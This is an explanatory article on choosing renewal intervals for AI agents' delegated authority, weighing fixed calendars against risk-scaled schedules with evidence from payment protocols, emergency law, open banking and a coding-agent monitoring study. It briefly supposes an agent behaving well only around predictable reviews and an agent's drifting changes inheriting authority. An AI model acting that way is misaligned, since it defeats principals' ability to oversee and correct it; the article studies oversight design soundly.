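# How often a delegated AI mandate should come up for renewal

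## What a renewable mandate is and what the interval decides

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by planning, calling other software and acting on the results. Some goals, such as keeping a shop in stock or waiting for the price of a flight to fall, take far longer than one sitting. A person who delegates such a goal also gives the agent some authority to spend money, send messages or change files, and has to decide how long that authority lasts. It can last until somebody revokes it, or it can expire on a set date unless the person renews it, as driving licences and work permits do. If it expires, the person also has to decide how far apart the renewals should be.

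Nobody seems to have randomly assigned renewal intervals of different lengths to similar agents and compared the results. The case for any particular interval therefore rests on models, on experiments with much more frequent approvals, and on the experience of institutions that were renewing people's authority long before AI.

### The mandate and its renewal

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) defines a mandate as the record of what an agent may do on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The record covers the goal or goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and any constraints. The principal must create it through their own act of authorization and be able to revoke it. A thermostat's setpoint just about qualifies, because the householder sets it, the device works to it, and the householder can change it at will. The paper is theoretical and reports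 no experiments. Its definition leaves the duration for the principal to fill in and gives no guidance on how long a mandate should run.

Ferreira separates the principal from the agent's owner, who keeps the agent running and can switch it off. The two may be different parties, as when a vendor operates an agent for a customer. Revoking the mandate ends the agent's authority but does not shut the agent down. Renewal concerns authority, so the principal decides whether to renew.

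A renewal is a decision by the principal to continue, change or end the whole mandate. The renewal interval is the limit on how long the agent may run, or how much it may do, between two renewals. If the principal makes no decision within that limit, the mandate lapses and the agent's authority ends. Lapse makes the arrangement effective because it happens even when the principal is ill, busy or has forgotten that the agent exists.

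Several other safeguards look like renewal. Per-action approval is consent to a single step, such as running one command or placing one order. A principal can approve forty orders without ever considering whether the agent should still be placing them. In continuous monitoring, a person or program watches the agent and steps in when something looks wrong. This can catch trouble between renewals, but it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the mandate should continue.

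The automatic refresh of a credential is the easiest to confuse with renewal, because engineers use the same word for both. A credential is the digital pass that a program presents to another system, often a short-lived token. Before the token expires, the agent's software can automatically exchange it for a new one. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, mention a variant in which the credential stays valid only while a controlling program keeps sending a "heartbeat" signal. This limits how long authority lasts after the controller is lost. Neither process requires a person to judge whether the task still makes sense, and an organisation can issue tokens that last minutes under a delegation that lasts years.

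A quick way to tell these apart is to ask what happens when the principal does nothing. A mandate due for renewal lapses, a single action that needs approval waits, and a monitored agent or a credential that refreshes itself carries on.

### How authority goes stale

A mandate's duration matters mainly when an agent keeps running after the person who started it has stopped watching. Zhu and Wang write that long-running agents routinely outlive the interaction that launched them, because they create queue entries, scheduled jobs, tasks for other agents and further credentials, any of which can still have effects after the original process has stopped. They take this as given and do not measure how long agents run in practice.

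The reasons for a grant of authority can disappear while the grant is still in force. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that was once valid but has since become stale, excessive or ambiguous. The task may be complete, the user may have changed the instructions, or the object the agent works on may have become more sensitive. An expiry time on the token deals with only part of this, because the token may outlast the task or expire partway through it. If it expires partway through, the system requires a new authorization without anyone reconstructing what the old one was for. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, attribute part of the difficulty to the token, whose contents are fixed when it is issued. They prefer to treat delegation as a contract term, with conditions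 that the system checks afresh at each use.

Drift is change over time that makes the last renewal a worse guide to the present. It can occur in the agent, in its surroundings or in what the principal wants. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) examines drift in the agent and its task. In its example, a coding agent has permission to diagnose a failing test. The agent later stores untrusted output as a reusable rule, replaces a local test routine with one that uses the network, or passes the next phase to a second agent that releases software. If the original permission stays in force, the changed agent inherits authority that the user considered only for the earlier one. Authority can also become outdated when every component stays the same. For example, an agent with the same model and tools may move from testing code to publishing it, which has more serious consequences.

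In Zhang and Zhang's scheme, the grant lists in advance the kinds of change under which it remains valid, and a monitor outside the agent's control suspends it when any other kind occurs. Authority therefore stops on an event instead of a date, and the scheme could work alongside a renewal interval. However, the monitor has to detect the change, and Zhang and Zhang do not cover how to infer what the user really wants, so a principal who had simply changed their mind would not trigger a suspension.

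### Expiry dates in agent protocols

Designers of agent protocols have begun to build in expiry. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol for purchases by AI agents, and it has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes uses such as buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100, or two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. Because the shopper won't be present when the agent pays, they sign an "open" mandate in advance. This mandate sets constraints such as the acceptable items, the merchants and the budget. The agent later "closes" the mandate by tying it to one particular transaction.

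An open mandate can include an "exp" field, which sets the time after which the mandate is no longer valid. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the smallest value that lets the agent complete its task. In a worked example in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a mandate for one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers expires an hour after it is issued. The model has no separate renewal step, so a shopper whose mandate has expired has to approve a new one.

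The recommendation works well for a purchase that the agent can make this afternoon. It helps less when the shopper is waiting for a price drop, since nobody knows beforehand how long the task will take. A task with no natural end, such as keeping a shop in stock, has no smallest value that completes it, so somebody has to choose the interval on other grounds.

Kroehl (2026), in *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*, proposes a more general format with three required parts: a mandate, a set of constraints, and a validity block that must contain a "not before" and a "not after" time. The sample envelope runs from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on the same day. Kroehl works for a company, CryptoKRI, and the document is an independent draft with no standing as an internet standard. Kroehl cites version 1.5 of the framework for AI agents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (May 2026), which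 recommends binding authorisations to a time or a session. Kroehl also describes a case study from that framework in which a human principal issues the agent a new credential before each cycle of work, specifying the records it may open and a maximum amount. This is closer to renewal than an expiry field alone, because a person has to act again each time. A date field cannot determine how closely the person looks before issuing the credential.

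### Two ways to get the interval wrong

Suppose a grocer lets an agent order stock. The goal is full shelves with little waste, the scope is three wholesalers, the limit is £2,000 a week, and the mandate lapses after four weeks unless the grocer renews it. In the second week, one wholesaler starts selling yoghurt in trays of twelve under the product code it previously used for single pots. The agent keeps ordering forty, so the shop receives 480 pots. The order comes from one of the three wholesalers and costs well under the weekly limit.

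The wholesaler's change is drift. The over-ordering is a fault, a state in which the agent is doing something the principal would stop if they knew about it. Drift does not always produce a fault, and faults can have other causes. An agent has to translate its mandate into working rules, and Ferreira notes that this is one of the first places where delegation can fail. The grocer's agent, for example, might have misread "little waste" on its first morning.

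The catch rate is the probability that one renewal detects an existing fault. It is usually below 1, partly because the principal sees only a record of the agent's behaviour, not its internal state. For example, a grocer who reads a one-page summary of weekly spending could easily miss the problem with the yoghurt.

Once the grocer notices the fault, two lengths of time determine how much of the damage remains. The reversal window is the time during which an action can still be undone at acceptable cost, such as three days if the wholesaler takes back unopened trays for that long. The response time runs from detecting the fault to having stopped it and begun to undo it. Stopping it can take longer than switching off the agent, because actions already scheduled may still go through. Zhu and Wang tested this in a small software experiment, with no real suppliers attached, in which an action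 was already scheduled when the shutdown began. The action still went through in two runs where the controller only cancelled the task, and in a third where it only retired the authority at its source. It did not go through when the receiving end also had a barrier against the old authority. A grocer who switches the agent off may therefore still have to phone the wholesaler about tomorrow's delivery.

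With an interval that is too long, the fault keeps running. Some arithmetic makes this more exact. Let *T* be the interval and *c* the catch rate, and suppose that a fault is equally likely to begin at any moment between two renewals and that every renewal has the same independent chance of catching it. The fault waits *T*/2 on average for the next renewal, and then, on average, a further (1 − *c*)/*c* intervals for the renewal that catches it. So

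mean time until detection = *T* × (1/*c* − 1/2).

If the grocer renews every 28 days and catches four in five faults at each renewal, a fault runs for 21 days on average before anyone notices. Renewing weekly with the same catch rate cuts that to a little over 5 days. Response time adds to both figures. The numbers are invented, and they assume that each renewal has an independent chance of catching a fault. That is optimistic, because a summary that obscures the yoghurt one week will probably obscure it the next.

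An interval that is too short takes up the principal's time and gives a busy principal more chances to miss a renewal date, which stops the agent when it should have continued. It may also lower the catch rate. If the grocer only glances at each weekly renewal and *c* drops from 0.8 to 0.3, the average fault runs for almost 20 days, and four times as many reviews have shortened it by only one day. Surapani and colleagues warn that too much reauthorization leads to fatigue and blanket "remember my approval" grants, and that too little leaves stale authority in place. This is a design judgement, and they measure neither effect. Whether people examine less when they have to approve more often is an empirical question, and the drop from 0.8 to 0.3 is only an illustration.

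### Four rules for choosing

A fixed calendar gives every mandate the same interval, so the grocer reviews the agent on the first Monday of each month, whatever it has been doing. An interval scaled to risk is shorter for an agent that could do more harm or has less of a track record, so an agent with a £2,000 limit comes up for renewal more often than one with a £50 limit. An interval scaled to how fast consequences accumulate depends on a running total instead of elapsed time. The grocer might renew after every £5,000 of orders, whether that takes three weeks or three months. An interval that keeps actions reversible is the reversal window minus the response time. If the wholesaler takes back yoghurt for three days and the grocer needs one day to respond, the interval is two days.

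## The case for a fixed calendar

Under a fixed calendar, the grocer's ordering agent comes up for renewal on the same day as the agent that answers customers' emails and the one that pays the electricity bill. The main argument for a fixed calendar is that a principal can apply it while knowing little and taking little on trust.

### What a date does well

Setting a renewal interval by risk requires an estimate of how much harm an agent could do and how likely that harm is. The principal has to make the first estimate when they have the least experience of the agent. In the yoghurt example, the trouble came from a wholesaler that reused a product code. Someone rating the ordering agent a week earlier would have looked at its spending limit and past orders, found nothing alarming and perhaps allowed it three months, whereas a fixed monthly calendar would have required a review within a month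 regardless of the rating.

An optimistic assessment can't postpone a fixed renewal date. When the interval depends on a measurement, whoever supplies the measurement has some influence over when the review happens. A vendor paid by the month would like a low risk rating, and so would the manager who bought the agent. If the figure comes from the agent's own log, an error in the agent can postpone the review that would have found it. For instance, an agent that records a cancelled and reissued order as a single order will be late to reach any limit on the number of orders. The agent doesn't control the calendar, so its errors can't delay a review set for a fixed date, as long as someone else also holds the expiry date.

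Dates are also easy to audit. To tell whether a mandate was in force on 3 March, an auditor needs the date of the last renewal and the length of the interval. If the interval is scaled to risk, the auditor also needs the risk score, the evidence behind it and the version of the scoring method used at the time. Outsiders can enforce a date for the same reason. A wholesaler that receives an order can compare an expiry time, such as the one in an AP2 mandate, with its own clock. It can't check a spending total as easily, because it doesn't see what the agent has ordered from the other two wholesalers.

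A known date also lets reviewers prepare. The grocer can ask the wholesalers for statements and keep the morning free, and reviewing several agents together makes it easier to spot one whose spending is out of line. But a vendor can also tidy up the week before, and an agent whose behavior improves when an inspection is predictable may behave well only around the renewal date. Unannounced checks between renewals would help.

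Finally, a date makes lapse the default, so no mandate can run for longer than one interval without the principal acting to continue it.

A fixed calendar guarantees only that the mandate will come up for renewal at set intervals, and it doesn't determine how likely each renewal is to catch a fault. By the earlier formula, if monthly renewals each have a 5% chance of catching a fault, the average fault lasts 19.5 months. Researchers have tried fixed checking intervals on coding agents, in an experiment that the next section describes, but legislators and bank regulators have much longer experience of what happens when a scheduled review comes due.

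### Annual renewal of national emergencies

Declaring a national emergency lets a US President use powers that other statutes reserve for emergencies. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in the 1970s because of concern that these powers stayed in force continuously and that Congress did not review them once they were active, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2023). The Act ended the existing emergencies and set two schedules for new ones.

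Under the annual schedule, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the President, in the ninety days before, publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. Under the six-month schedule, in every six-month period that the emergency continues, each House of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on a resolution to end it, according to the text published by govinfo, the US government's document service.

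Presidents have renewed many national emergencies. The Federation of American Scientists (2019), citing a Senate report, put the number in effect in October 2019 at 34. The later *Fact Sheet Reforming the National Emergencies Act* from POGO, a watchdog group, counts more than 40. President Carter declared the oldest, over Iran, in November 1979, and he and his successors have renewed it more than forty times. Renewal isn't always automatic, since other emergencies have ended. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* lists both those still in effect and those that have ended, by President.

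Congress has made much less use of its own schedule. With 34 emergencies in effect, the Act requires each House to consider 68 votes a year. Yet neither House passed a resolution to end an emergency until 2019, when Congress voted to end the one President Trump had declared at the southern border. He vetoed the resolution. In 2023 Congress ended the covid-19 emergency, with President Biden's signature. This record is compatible with the Act, which requires each House to consider a vote but not to hold one, as LegiList's *HR 868* notes in summarising a 2023 bill. That bill would have made the vote compulsory, but it got no further than its introduction. A House can consider a vote without doing anything visible, so the votes held are the only practical measure of whether Congress kept to the timetable.

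Forty renewals can result from careful approval or from reflexive approval, meaning approval given without an examination that could have led to refusal. Many of these emergencies support economic sanctions, and a government could re-examine its Iran sanctions every autumn and have good reason to keep them each time. Telling careful from reflexive approval requires evidence of the examination itself. POGO proposes that the President send Congress a report with each renewal, covering the circumstances that make it necessary, how long the emergency is likely to last and what the President did under it in the past year. Readers could then at least see whether the reasons had changed.

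Under the National Emergencies Act, the President holds the emergency powers and also signs the notice that renews them. Congress, which granted the powers, has to pass a measure to take them back. If a delegated mandate worked this way, the agent would renew its own authority and the principal would have to object in time. Objecting has also become harder. The original 1976 text let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the President's signature. After the Supreme Court ruled against that kind of measure in 1983, Congress changed the requirement to a joint resolution, which the President can veto. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues in testimony to Congress that the Act makes it far too easy for presidents to keep emergencies in place indefinitely.

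This is a warning for the design of AI mandates, because a mandate with an annual expiry date can still run for decades if whoever benefits from renewal also performs it. Very little of this helps predict how AI agents will behave, since party politics has a lot to do with how Congress treats a President.

### Re-authentication in open banking

Open banking produced almost the opposite result. It lets customers give an outside firm access to data from their bank accounts, so that a budgeting app, for instance, can show the balances of several accounts on one screen. EU law required strong customer authentication each time, meaning a login with at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. Regulators then made an exemption for balances and recent transactions. A bank could skip the login if the customer had authenticated at the first access and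 did so again at least every 90 days. The European Banking Authority thought that requiring a login for every access would have undermined these services as businesses, according to its *Final Report on Draft RTS Amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022). The exemption applied from September 2019 in both the EU and the UK.

If the customer did nothing, the app lost access, so the rule is a fair analogue of a mandate with an expiry date. The important difference is that the customer was proving their identity, which is not the same as deciding whether the app should continue.

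The 90-day interval was the same for a budgeting app that someone had tried once and for software that kept a company's books. Because banks could choose whether to use the exemption, customers often had to log in more frequently than every 90 days, and at some banks they had to do so at every access. Each bank also counted its 90 days separately, so a customer with four banks might have to log in on four different dates, without the convenience of a common one.

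Many customers dropped out. The European Banking Authority recorded estimates from three trade associations representing the outside firms. One reported that its members were losing up to 50% of their customers every 90 days. Another gave a typical range of 20–40%. The third gave 13–65%, depending on the business model, and nearly 100% where a bank demanded a login for every access. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) cited one trade association's figure of 20–40%, according to the trade news site Finextra. The two regulators may have been repeating the same estimate, since the ranges are identical.

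Losses on that scale compound quickly. If 20% of customers leave at each 90-day renewal, 41% remain after four renewals, or roughly a year. If 40% leave each time, 13% remain. If renewals came every 180 days with the same loss at each, 64% and 36% would remain after the same period. These figures are rough, because the least interested customers probably leave first, and the loss rate then falls.

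The estimates came from businesses that wanted the rule changed. Some respondents to the European consultation, which drew 1,278 replies, argued that customers were leaving because they no longer wanted the services. If so, the rule was ending access that people had stopped caring about, as an expiry date should. The UK's business department disagreed, saying in a passage quoted in Curinos' *FCA to overturn 90-day Open Banking quagmire* that the requirement "appears to cause attrition even among engaged consumers". Neither side produced a figure for how many of the lost customers had meant to leave. One way to estimate this would have been to count how many later reconnected the same app.

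Expiry also posed a risk to people who kept using the app. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA was concerned that customers might make financial decisions based on outdated information once the app could no longer refresh its data.

The two jurisdictions then fixed the same rule in different ways. From 25 July 2023, the EU kept the login but lengthened the interval to 180 days, according to Financial Institutions News' *SCA amendments to apply from 25 July 2023* (2022). Some respondents had asked the European Banking Authority to stay at 90 days, and others had asked for a year or more. The authority chose 180 days to balance security and innovation, and judged the added risk of fraud insignificant. It also required banks to apply the exemption when customers use an outside firm, so banks could no longer ask for a login at every access. The 180 days are a maximum, because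 *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 3.8.2022* (European Commission, 2022) lets a bank demand a login earlier if it has documented reasons to suspect fraud.

The UK kept the 90-day interval when the Financial Conduct Authority's *PS21/19* (2021) exempted customers from repeating the bank login. Instead, the outside firm must ask customers every 90 days to reconfirm that they want the sharing to continue, and PwC explains that access must stop if they don't. The change came into force on 26 March 2022, and Open Banking's *FCA updates guidance on 90-day Strong Customer Authentication* (2022) says the FCA wanted most banks to adopt it by 30 September.

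A comparison of customer losses after these two changes would be the most useful evidence for setting an interval, but the figures above all predate the changes. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Open banking and the FCA* reports that UK open banking now has over 16 million active users, but too much else has changed for that growth to show whether the new question worked better than the old login.

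For AI mandates, the episode is good evidence that a short uniform interval can burden arrangements that carry little risk. The permission only let the firms read the data, not move money, and customers could withdraw it at any time. The episode is weaker evidence about how many principals would let an agent's mandate lapse, because clicking "continue" takes much less effort than logging in to four banks.

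### How far the date is to blame

People who favour fixed dates can reply that neither case shows a fault in the date itself. Congress set a default under which an emergency continues if Congress does nothing. The European rule required people to prove their identity, when it would have been more useful to ask whether they still wanted the service. On this argument, a fixed date would work if the default or the question were changed.

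American reform proposals support this reply. The ARTICLE ONE Act, as the Federation of American Scientists described it in 2019, would have made an emergency expire after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The Brennan Center wants the same limit, with congressional approval for every later renewal. A draft dated 8 June, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would end an emergency on the earliest of several dates, some set by the bill's own timetable. These proposals keep the calendar but shift the burden of acting from the body that granted the power to the person who wants to keep using it.

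The UK's reform of the 90-day rule also supports a fixed calendar, since the FCA kept the interval. So does the advice of the Financial Services Consumer Panel (2021), which represents consumers' interests to the FCA. The panel accepted that a login every 90 days across all accounts might be too cumbersome, but it thought some friction was desirable and asked the FCA to extend the period to six months or a year instead of abolishing it. It argued that expiry protects customers who have become inactive or are less at ease with digital services. These customers are the least likely to look for a "revoke" button. The panel also wanted banks to remind customers every 90 days who was reading their data and how to stop it, which would have separated the reminder from the expiry.

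The reply is less convincing on the effort that renewals take. A better question makes each renewal easier and more useful, but someone still has to answer it, and a principal with thirty agents on a monthly calendar has 360 renewals a year. Some of those agents will do only low-risk work, such as sorting photographs. The European Banking Authority evidently thought that 90 days was too short in itself, since it doubled the interval and kept the login. A defender of the calendar can propose a longer interval for everybody, as the consumer panel did, but then the riskiest mandates also wait longer for renewal. The same interval has to suit both low-risk and high-risk mandates, and improving the default doesn't remove that conflict.

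Part of the case for a fixed calendar still holds. The annual emergency and the 90-day login had very different outcomes, and much of the difference was probably due to who had to act and how much effort it took. A President's staff can prepare a notice every year as a matter of routine, but a customer with no strong interest in a budgeting app won't go through four logins to keep it. Someone drawing up a mandate for an AI agent should therefore settle who can renew it before deciding whether the interval should be four weeks or six. If the agent or the vendor who runs it can submit the renewal, the expiry date offers little protection. The renewal screen should also have the grocer decide whether the agent should still be ordering stock, because logging in again doesn't require that decision.

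### A month for a slow agent and for a fast one

Even with a better default and a better question, calendar time is a good measure of exposure only when activity runs at a fairly steady pace. For a budgeting app that reads a balance a few times a day, 90 days means about the same exposure for each customer.

AI agents vary far more in how much they do in a month. An agent that checks the price of a flight four times a day and buys a ticket when the price falls makes 120 checks and at most one purchase in 30 days. An agent that changes a company's product listings once a minute around the clock makes 43,200 changes in the same period. With monthly renewal, the second agent's principal would review the mandate only after all those changes had been made. An interval short enough for the second agent would have the first agent's principal renewing a mandate under which the agent had bought nothing.

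A single agent's pace can also change. If a vendor installs a faster model, or runs ten copies instead of one, activity between renewals may increase tenfold while the renewal dates stay the same. An auditor who checks only the dates will find nothing wrong. A principal could avoid this by requiring renewal after a set number of actions or amount of money spent, but would then need a count that the agent can't get wrong.

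## The case for scaling the interval to risk and to the agent's record

On a monthly calendar, an agent that sorts photographs comes up for renewal as often as one that can spend £2,000 a week. Scaling the interval to risk shifts attention from the first to the second. If the principal with thirty agents reviewed the two riskiest weekly, eight monthly and the other twenty twice a year, the annual total would fall from 360 renewals to 240, and the two riskiest would be reviewed more than four times as often.

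### From a risk estimate to an interval

The principal first estimates how likely a fault is over some period and how much harm it would do before anyone stopped it. They then put the agent in a risk tier, such as low, medium or high, because estimates this rough don't support finer distinctions. Each tier has its own renewal interval. After each renewal, the principal lengthens the interval if the agent has done well and shortens it if a fault has come to light.

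A sensible scheme lets severity alone put an agent in the top tier, because multiplying likelihood by harm can give a minor fault and a ruinous one the same score. Suppose the grocer thinks the ordering agent has a one-in-twenty chance each month of a fault that costs £400, an expected loss of £20 a month. A second agent, which pays the suppliers, might have a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of sending £20,000 to the wrong account. Its expected loss is also £20 a month, so multiplication would put both agents in the same tier, even though a small shop could absorb a £400 loss many times and might not survive losing £20,000.

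The tiers don't determine how much shorter a riskier agent's interval should be. In a simple cost model, the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the risk, so an agent with four times the expected harm should have half the interval.

The principal sets the first interval using only what they know before the agent starts work. Revising it based on experience needs separate evidence, because a run of clean renewals could be a poor reason to review less often even if the initial ratings were sound.

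### What Singapore's guidance recommends

Recent guidance on AI agents favours this approach. In May 2026, Singapore hosted a meeting of researchers, AI companies and government bodies on priorities for AI safety research. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the outcome in July as the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed.

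Under the companion report's tenth principle, people should make decisions at defined points, which depend on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. If an agent proves reliable, people can relax the approval requirements, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Developers should adjust the agent's autonomy using data about its performance instead of fixing it once. In a scheme from Amazon Web Services, a system can also lose autonomy, which happens automatically when it detects a security event.

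None of the ten principles specifies an interval. The tenth is mostly about approving individual actions, so a reliable agent earns permission to take more steps without asking, not a longer time before its whole mandate comes up for renewal. The fourth is closer to renewal because it treats permission to deploy an agent as something to reassess while the agent operates. Bengio and colleagues call the companion report's findings exploratory and acknowledge that governance has not kept pace with how organisations grant and adjust autonomy. The report surveys recommended practice, so it can't establish that agents given more freedom for good behaviour continue to behave well.

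The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has published two relevant documents. The first, from July 2026, proposes a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says the framework covers what an agent may do, how to assess an action before the agent carries it out and what records to keep, and notes that it isn't regulatory guidance. Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* adds that the framework defines what triggers human involvement. These are again decisions about particular actions.

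The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on managing AI risk on 7 October 2026, and they start to take effect a year later. Financial firms have to assess each use of AI, taking into account how autonomous the system is and what would happen if it performed poorly, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). Basic policies are enough for proofreading emails, while decisions about credit or insurance need closer scrutiny. Firms should also review their controls regularly, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026), but the article gives no specific interval. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

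Scaling reviews to risk appeals to firms partly because of cost. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that oversight should depend on risk. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. MongoDB sells to companies that build such systems, so it has an interest in cheaper oversight, and one agent is weak evidence for a general figure. But if the proportion is close to typical, a firm with hundreds of agents will try hard to find reviews it can drop.

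### Two precedents outside AI

Breast screening, like a renewal schedule, checks at set intervals for problems that may have begun since the last check, and every extra check has drawbacks. The WISDOM trial, which Esserman and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2025, compared a fixed screening interval with one scaled to risk.

Researchers in the United States randomly assigned 28,372 women aged 40 to 74 to annual mammograms or to a schedule based on each woman's risk, estimated from genetic tests, family history, breast density and other factors. Women at the highest risk alternated between a mammogram and an MRI every six months. Those at elevated risk had a mammogram every year, and those at average risk every two years. Women in their forties at low risk had none until they turned 50 or their estimated risk rose.

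The rate of cancers at stage IIB or beyond was no worse in the risk-based group than in the annual group, within a margin the researchers had set in advance. The main worry had been that longer gaps would let more cancers reach that stage before detection. The researchers had also hoped for fewer biopsies, but the risk-based schedule did not reduce them.

This is strong evidence that a risk-based schedule can match a uniform one when the ratings are good. The ratings in WISDOM were unusually good because they came from models fitted to years of data on large numbers of women. A grocer rating an ordering agent must rely on a guess and perhaps a vendor's brochure. The trial also examined the women at highest risk differently as well as more often, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the interval. And an agent or its vendor might behave differently because a review is due, which a tumour doesn't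 do before a scan.

US research ethics boards have scaled their review intervals to risk for decades. Under the Common Rule, the policy that covers most federally funded research on people, a board must approve a study before it begins and then conduct "continuing review" while it runs. The board sets the interval according to the degree of risk, up to a maximum of one year. It might review a trial of a hazardous drug after three months and a less risky trial after twelve.

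The 2018 revision of the rule went further and removed continuing review for much low-risk research. A board no longer has to re-examine studies that qualified for a simplified initial review, or studies that have only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up left. If it chooses to keep reviewing such a study, it must record why. The agencies behind the revision wanted boards to spend less time on reviews that did little to protect participants.

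The duties that accompany the review interval are as useful to someone designing an AI mandate as the interval itself. Researchers must get approval before they change a study, except to remove an immediate hazard, so a study without annual review can't quietly become a riskier one. Boards also need a procedure for deciding which studies require someone other than the researchers to confirm that nothing important has changed. An agent's mandate that dropped periodic renewal without these two duties would be much less strict than the research rule. The rule is an example of design rather than a trial, so it can't show whether participants were safer under risk-based intervals than they would have been under a uniform one.

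### An adaptive schedule for coding agents

Neither precedent involves an interval that an individual earns by doing well. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that on AI agents, which tried to fix bugs while a second AI model, the monitor, inspected their work at intervals and gave them guidance. The tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems from open-source Python projects. A fix counted as a success only if it passed the project's tests for the bug and broke no tests that had passed before.

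The first tests used fixed intervals. An agent built on the model GPT-5-mini attempted 300 tasks without a monitor, solving 145 and failing 155. It then repeated them with a monitor checking every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps, where a step is one round of reasoning and action, such as running a command. Of the 155 tasks it had originally failed, it solved 37 (23.87%) with a check every 3 steps and 22 (14.19%) with a check every 15. Of the tasks it had originally solved, it solved at least 88.28% again at every interval. Less frequent checks also reduced the number of tokens used, the units of text that a model processes, by about 30% in both groups.

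Frequent checks helped where the agent was in trouble and made little difference elsewhere, as a defender of risk-scaled intervals would expect. But Wang and colleagues formed the two groups by outcome, after the unmonitored attempts, and a principal choosing an interval at the start doesn't know which group a task belongs to. Grouping by outcome also exaggerates the contrast, because an agent that repeats a task sometimes gets a different result by luck. Some of the 155 failures would have become successes on a second unmonitored attempt, which the experiment didn't include for comparison. Luck is less likely to explain the decline from 37 to 22, since all four intervals used the same tasks.

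Cadence, the next system Wang and colleagues built, tries to identify the kind of case during the task. The first check comes at step 5. If the monitor finds the work on track or only slightly off, it gives advice, lets the agent's next action go ahead and adds two steps to the interval, up to a maximum of 20. If it finds the agent stuck or about to make things worse, it discards the proposed action, makes the agent choose another and resets the interval to 5. An agent that does well therefore has checks at steps 5, 12, 21, 32 and 45. If the monitor finds an agent in trouble at step 21, the next check comes at step 26.

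With a monitor running on GPT-5.2, Cadence raised the share of tasks solved by an agent called mini-swe-agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 17.00% to 42.33%. A simpler monitor that gave advice every 5 steps raised it to 34.00%. Cadence also raised the share solved by a second agent, Moatless, from 24.00% to 39.67%.

Cadence changed both when the monitor checked and what it could do at each check, so these gains combine the effects of both changes. Wang and colleagues also ran versions with only some of Cadence's parts, which help separate the two effects. The table gives the results for mini-swe-agent. In the advice-only column, the results for the three fixed schedules come from the simpler monitor, whose instructions may differ in other ways.

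| Schedule | Solved, advice only | Solved, advice or replacement | Checks per task, advice or replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 steps | 33.33% | 45.67% | 12.45 |
| Every 5 steps | 34.00% | 42.00% | 8.03 |
| Every 7 steps | 26.33% | 33.33% | 5.07 |
| Adaptive, starting at 5 | 35.00% | 42.33% | 5.90 |

Letting the monitor replace a bad action added between 7 and 12 percentage points to the success rate on every schedule. The adaptive schedule did almost exactly as well as checking every 5 steps, with about a quarter fewer checks. Checking every 3 steps took more than twice as many checks as the adaptive schedule and solved slightly more tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. So the adaptive schedule mainly reduced the number of checks, and most of the extra success came from letting the monitor replace bad actions.

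Wang and colleagues put more weight on the comparison with a fixed schedule of one check every 7 steps, which used a similar number of checks and solved 9 points fewer. They conclude that the timing of checks matters. However, the adaptive schedule made its first check earlier, at step 5. When they moved that check to step 7, the adaptive schedule solved 36.00%, less than 3 points above the fixed schedule. Much of the 9-point gap may therefore come from the earlier first check.

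When each good check added four steps to the interval instead of two, the share of tasks solved fell from 42.33% to 37.00%, and the agent was checked less often by under half a check per task. With six steps, the share fell to 34.00%. These results come from one benchmark, and small differences between them may not replicate, but they suggest that the interval should lengthen slowly as an agent passes its checks.

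Many failures also persisted despite better timing. Wang and colleagues examined 284 failed attempts by the two agents under Cadence. In 23, the agent finished before the monitor's first check. In 141, about half, the monitor checked but misdiagnosed the problem or gave poor guidance.

Unlike a grocer renewing a mandate, the monitor in this study was an AI model, which doesn't get bored or have a shop to run, so the study can't show how a person's attention changes with the interval. The monitor's checks came every few steps within a single coding task, and it corrected the agent's work rather than deciding whether the agent should keep its authority. The experiment supports adjusting the interval to recent performance, but it provides no basis for choosing between four weeks and eight.

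### Wrong tiers

A tier is only as accurate as the risk estimate behind it, and underestimating risk does more harm than overestimating it. If the grocer rates a harmless agent as high risk, the grocer wastes some mornings on renewals. But putting a dangerous agent on a six-month interval lets a fault last about 137 days on average before detection, even when each renewal catches four faults in five. Monthly renewal would have cut that to about 23 days.

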